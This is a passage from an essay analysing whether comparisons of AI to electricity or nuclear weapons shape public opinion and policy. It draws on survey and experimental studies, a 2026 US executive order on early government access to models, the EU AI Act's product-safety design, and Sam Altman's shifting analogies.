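Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions, one describing the AI in human terms and one avoiding them. A model might "think" in one version and have "mechanisms" in the other. They analysed answers from 815 Americans, who gave their views on AI before and after reading. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on subjects such as job losses, safety testing and whether AI is good for society.

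One group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risk instead, including a passage warning that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they became less confident in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, was about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The safety testing result deserves less weight than a ratio of 37 to 1 normally would, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order.

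Nobody can tell how much the nuclear comparison contributed, since it was one passage in three articles full of other warnings. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That fits the crime experiments, where reading about a crime wave influenced people more reliably than the word "beast" did. If substance does matter more, "AI is like nuclear weapons" could persuade people because they take it as a claim about danger, and a plain warning might work just as well. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same facts about AI and changing only the comparison.

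### What the public compares AI to

Neither comparison is prominent in how ordinary people describe AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most into 20 groups. The largest were tools such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10 percent), brains (10 percent) and search engines (9 percent). Smaller groups included genies, children, gods and thieves. No group was about electricity or nuclear technology, but about a tenth of the answers fitted no group, so a few people may have mentioned them.

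Electricity is probably a less popular comparison because the question was about how AI works, and people who have used a chatbot will think of something that answers them. Altman and Buffett were talking about AI's effects on countries, which most people don't see when they use it on their phones.

Cheng and colleagues also found that metaphors helped to predict attitudes. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it, and people who called it a thief did not. But someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, so this doesn't show that the metaphor caused the distrust.

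British results are similar. *UK Compass*, a survey report by the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, asked 2,911 adults in December 2025 how they would explain AI to a friend. About 24 percent described it in terms of minds or bodies and 22 percent as a machine. Journeys made up about a fifth of the metaphors used by politicians, executives and other prominent speakers, compared with 2 percent of the public's. About 6 percent of the prominent speakers' metaphors were about a race, which almost nobody in the public mentioned. The exact shares for prominent speakers are unreliable because the sample had only 465 metaphors, but the difference from the public is large enough to take seriously. The race metaphor may matter more to policy than the comparison to electricity or nuclear power, because it implies that slowing down means losing.

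People seem to want control over AI even without a comparison to persuade them. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely American voters polled in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A majority also preferred binding oversight to the alternative in every pair of policies the pollsters offered. The institute campaigns on AI safety, and almost anyone would support an off switch if nobody mentioned its drawbacks, but with opinions this lopsided, a comparison could add little support.

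### What would count as evidence

Hatz considers the nuclear analogy especially common and influential, and finds that nuclear models dominate proposals about AI's catastrophic and international risks. This is good evidence that the comparison affects what researchers propose. It is much weaker evidence that the comparison affects what governments do, and they have not set up anything like an IAEA for AI.

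*Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) explains why it is hard to check whether metaphors change government policy. Researchers define a "frame" in different ways and often invent new categories for each group of texts, so their results are difficult to compare. Some use findings from laboratory experiments to suggest that a politician's metaphor must have had an effect. Counting metaphors in speeches can show which ones politicians used, but not whether the metaphors affected their decisions.

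The most obvious way to check whether a comparison changed a policy is to look at timing. A comparison can't have caused a decision that officials had already made, so it should appear in drafts or private notes from when they were still choosing between options. But appearing before the decision doesn't prove that the comparison caused it. The American military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of war like land or sea, and Maas reports that this helped bring about US Cyber Command. That may be right, but it's also possible that commanders who wanted a bigger role in computer security liked the term because it helped justify one.

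If an AI law includes a feature of nuclear regulation that makes no sense for AI, that feature was probably copied. This is better evidence of influence than a sensible feature, such as inspection, which could have come from aviation or food safety. Teachers suspect copying for the same reason when two pupils give the same wrong answer. Researchers could also repeat the crime experiment with officials, giving them briefings that differ only in the comparison and asking them to choose a policy.

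### Two American decisions

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but treats the result as licensing in practice, partly because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that same month.

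The nuclear comparison was available beforehand, since OpenAI's founders had called for IAEA-style inspection three years earlier. But the framework looks little like nuclear regulation, under which a plant needs a licence and inspectors don't depend on the owner's goodwill. It also lacks the controlled prices and duty to serve every customer that are part of electricity regulation. The government had a more direct reason than either analogy to want early access to new models, because Anthropic's Mythos models were so useful for attacking and defending computer systems that the company offered them only to selected organisations.

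They may still have often compared AI to the Manhattan Project in private. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Unless the drafts are released, there is little evidence beyond the order of events that either comparison led to the policy.

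The dispute that September over slowing AI down is easier to judge. In an essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for a slower pace. The heads of several other AI companies supported a slowdown, and President Trump rejected the idea. Both sides had used the nuclear comparison long before. Amodei had used it to oppose chip sales to China, and Trump's energy secretary had used it to urge a second Manhattan Project. In his November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project.

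Both sides compare AI to nuclear weapons, so the comparison can't explain why they disagree. Amodei used the bomb to warn about what rivals might do with a dangerous technology, while the administration used the Manhattan Project as a model for developing such a technology first. Each seems to have chosen the part of nuclear history that suited a position it already held. The administration's view also fitted the "hands-off" approach to regulation that it was promoting at the G20 meeting at the start of that month.

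A comparison can make it easier for a policy to succeed even when policymakers chose the policy for other reasons. Calling a programme a new Manhattan Project, for example, can help a department get money from Congress and make opponents look unpatriotic.

### A law built on product safety

The European Union's AI Act draws little on either comparison. The European Commission, which proposed the Act in April 2021, adapted the system the EU already used to regulate goods such as toys and lifts. Makers of high-risk AI systems have to assess them against legal requirements, keep technical records and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys. The Act also bans a few uses of AI.

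This is the best example of a comparison shaping a law, because it led to a mistake in the draft. The Commission's draft tied many of its duties to a system's intended purpose, which works for a toy because the manufacturer knows what it is for. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still going through the legislature, and a chatbot that can write poems or computer programs has no single intended purpose. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024.

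Maas describes two further weaknesses of treating AI as a product. Product law does little about dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system. It also fits poorly with harms to people's rights that don't look like harms to consumers. The Act's later additions partly address the first problem, and its drafters tried to cover rights from the beginning, so the comparison with products influenced the law but didn't entirely determine it.

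Parra-Orlandoni and her colleagues blamed the Act's risk categories partly on people who think of AI as infrastructure, like electricity. Product-safety law is a simpler explanation, since it already applied stricter checks to more dangerous goods. The EU has strong powers to regulate what companies sell in its single market and much weaker ones over national security, so the Commission would have had good reason to use product law even if policymakers had compared AI to nuclear weapons.

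The rules for the largest models are weak evidence of nuclear influence. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which looks a little like the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium. But legislators set numerical thresholds for many things, including lorries and bank deposits.

### Speakers who use both

Sam Altman has used both comparisons in public, which makes him a useful test of why people choose one.

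| Date | Audience | Comparison | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Readers of a post by three OpenAI founders | IAEA | Inspection of the most powerful AI projects |
| February 2026 | An international summit in New Delhi | IAEA | An international body for AI |
| March 2026 | People who finance infrastructure | Electricity and water | More data centres and power stations |
| September 2026 | G20 ministers | Electricity | Adoption of AI by every country |

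Sceptics can say that Altman picks whichever comparison helps OpenAI. Investors are more likely to fund a company that resembles a utility than one that resembles a bomb maker, and ministers are more likely to buy from it. Even the IAEA comparison could help OpenAI, because a large developer can afford inspectors and lawyers more easily than a new competitor, and because needing an international watchdog makes a product sound impressive.

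One reply is that AI has features of both electricity and nuclear power. A chemical company can sell ammonium nitrate as fertiliser and also support controls on it because people have made bombs from it. OpenAI's founders drew this kind of distinction when they exempted weaker models from inspection. Altman's choice of audiences also fits this reply fairly well. He made one comparison to government representatives in New Delhi and the other to ministers at the G20, so he was not reserving electricity for investors and nuclear safeguards for governments.

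Both explanations can be true, since a company can benefit from saying something accurate. A better test of sincerity is whether a speaker accepts the burdens that come with a comparison. For electricity these include price controls and a duty to serve every customer, and for an IAEA-style agency they include outside inspectors. By this test Altman's record is mixed. In the 2023 post, he accepted inspection but did not specify the threshold at which it would apply. The government reviews he supported in September 2026 were voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably leave them.

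The American government has done much the same as Altman. Its energy secretary compared AI to the Manhattan Project when the aim was to build faster at home. At the G20, the government wanted other countries to adopt American AI, and its guests Altman and Huang compared AI to electricity. The Manhattan Project comparison is hard to reconcile with that goal, since it likens the technology the United States was eager to export to its wartime bomb programme.
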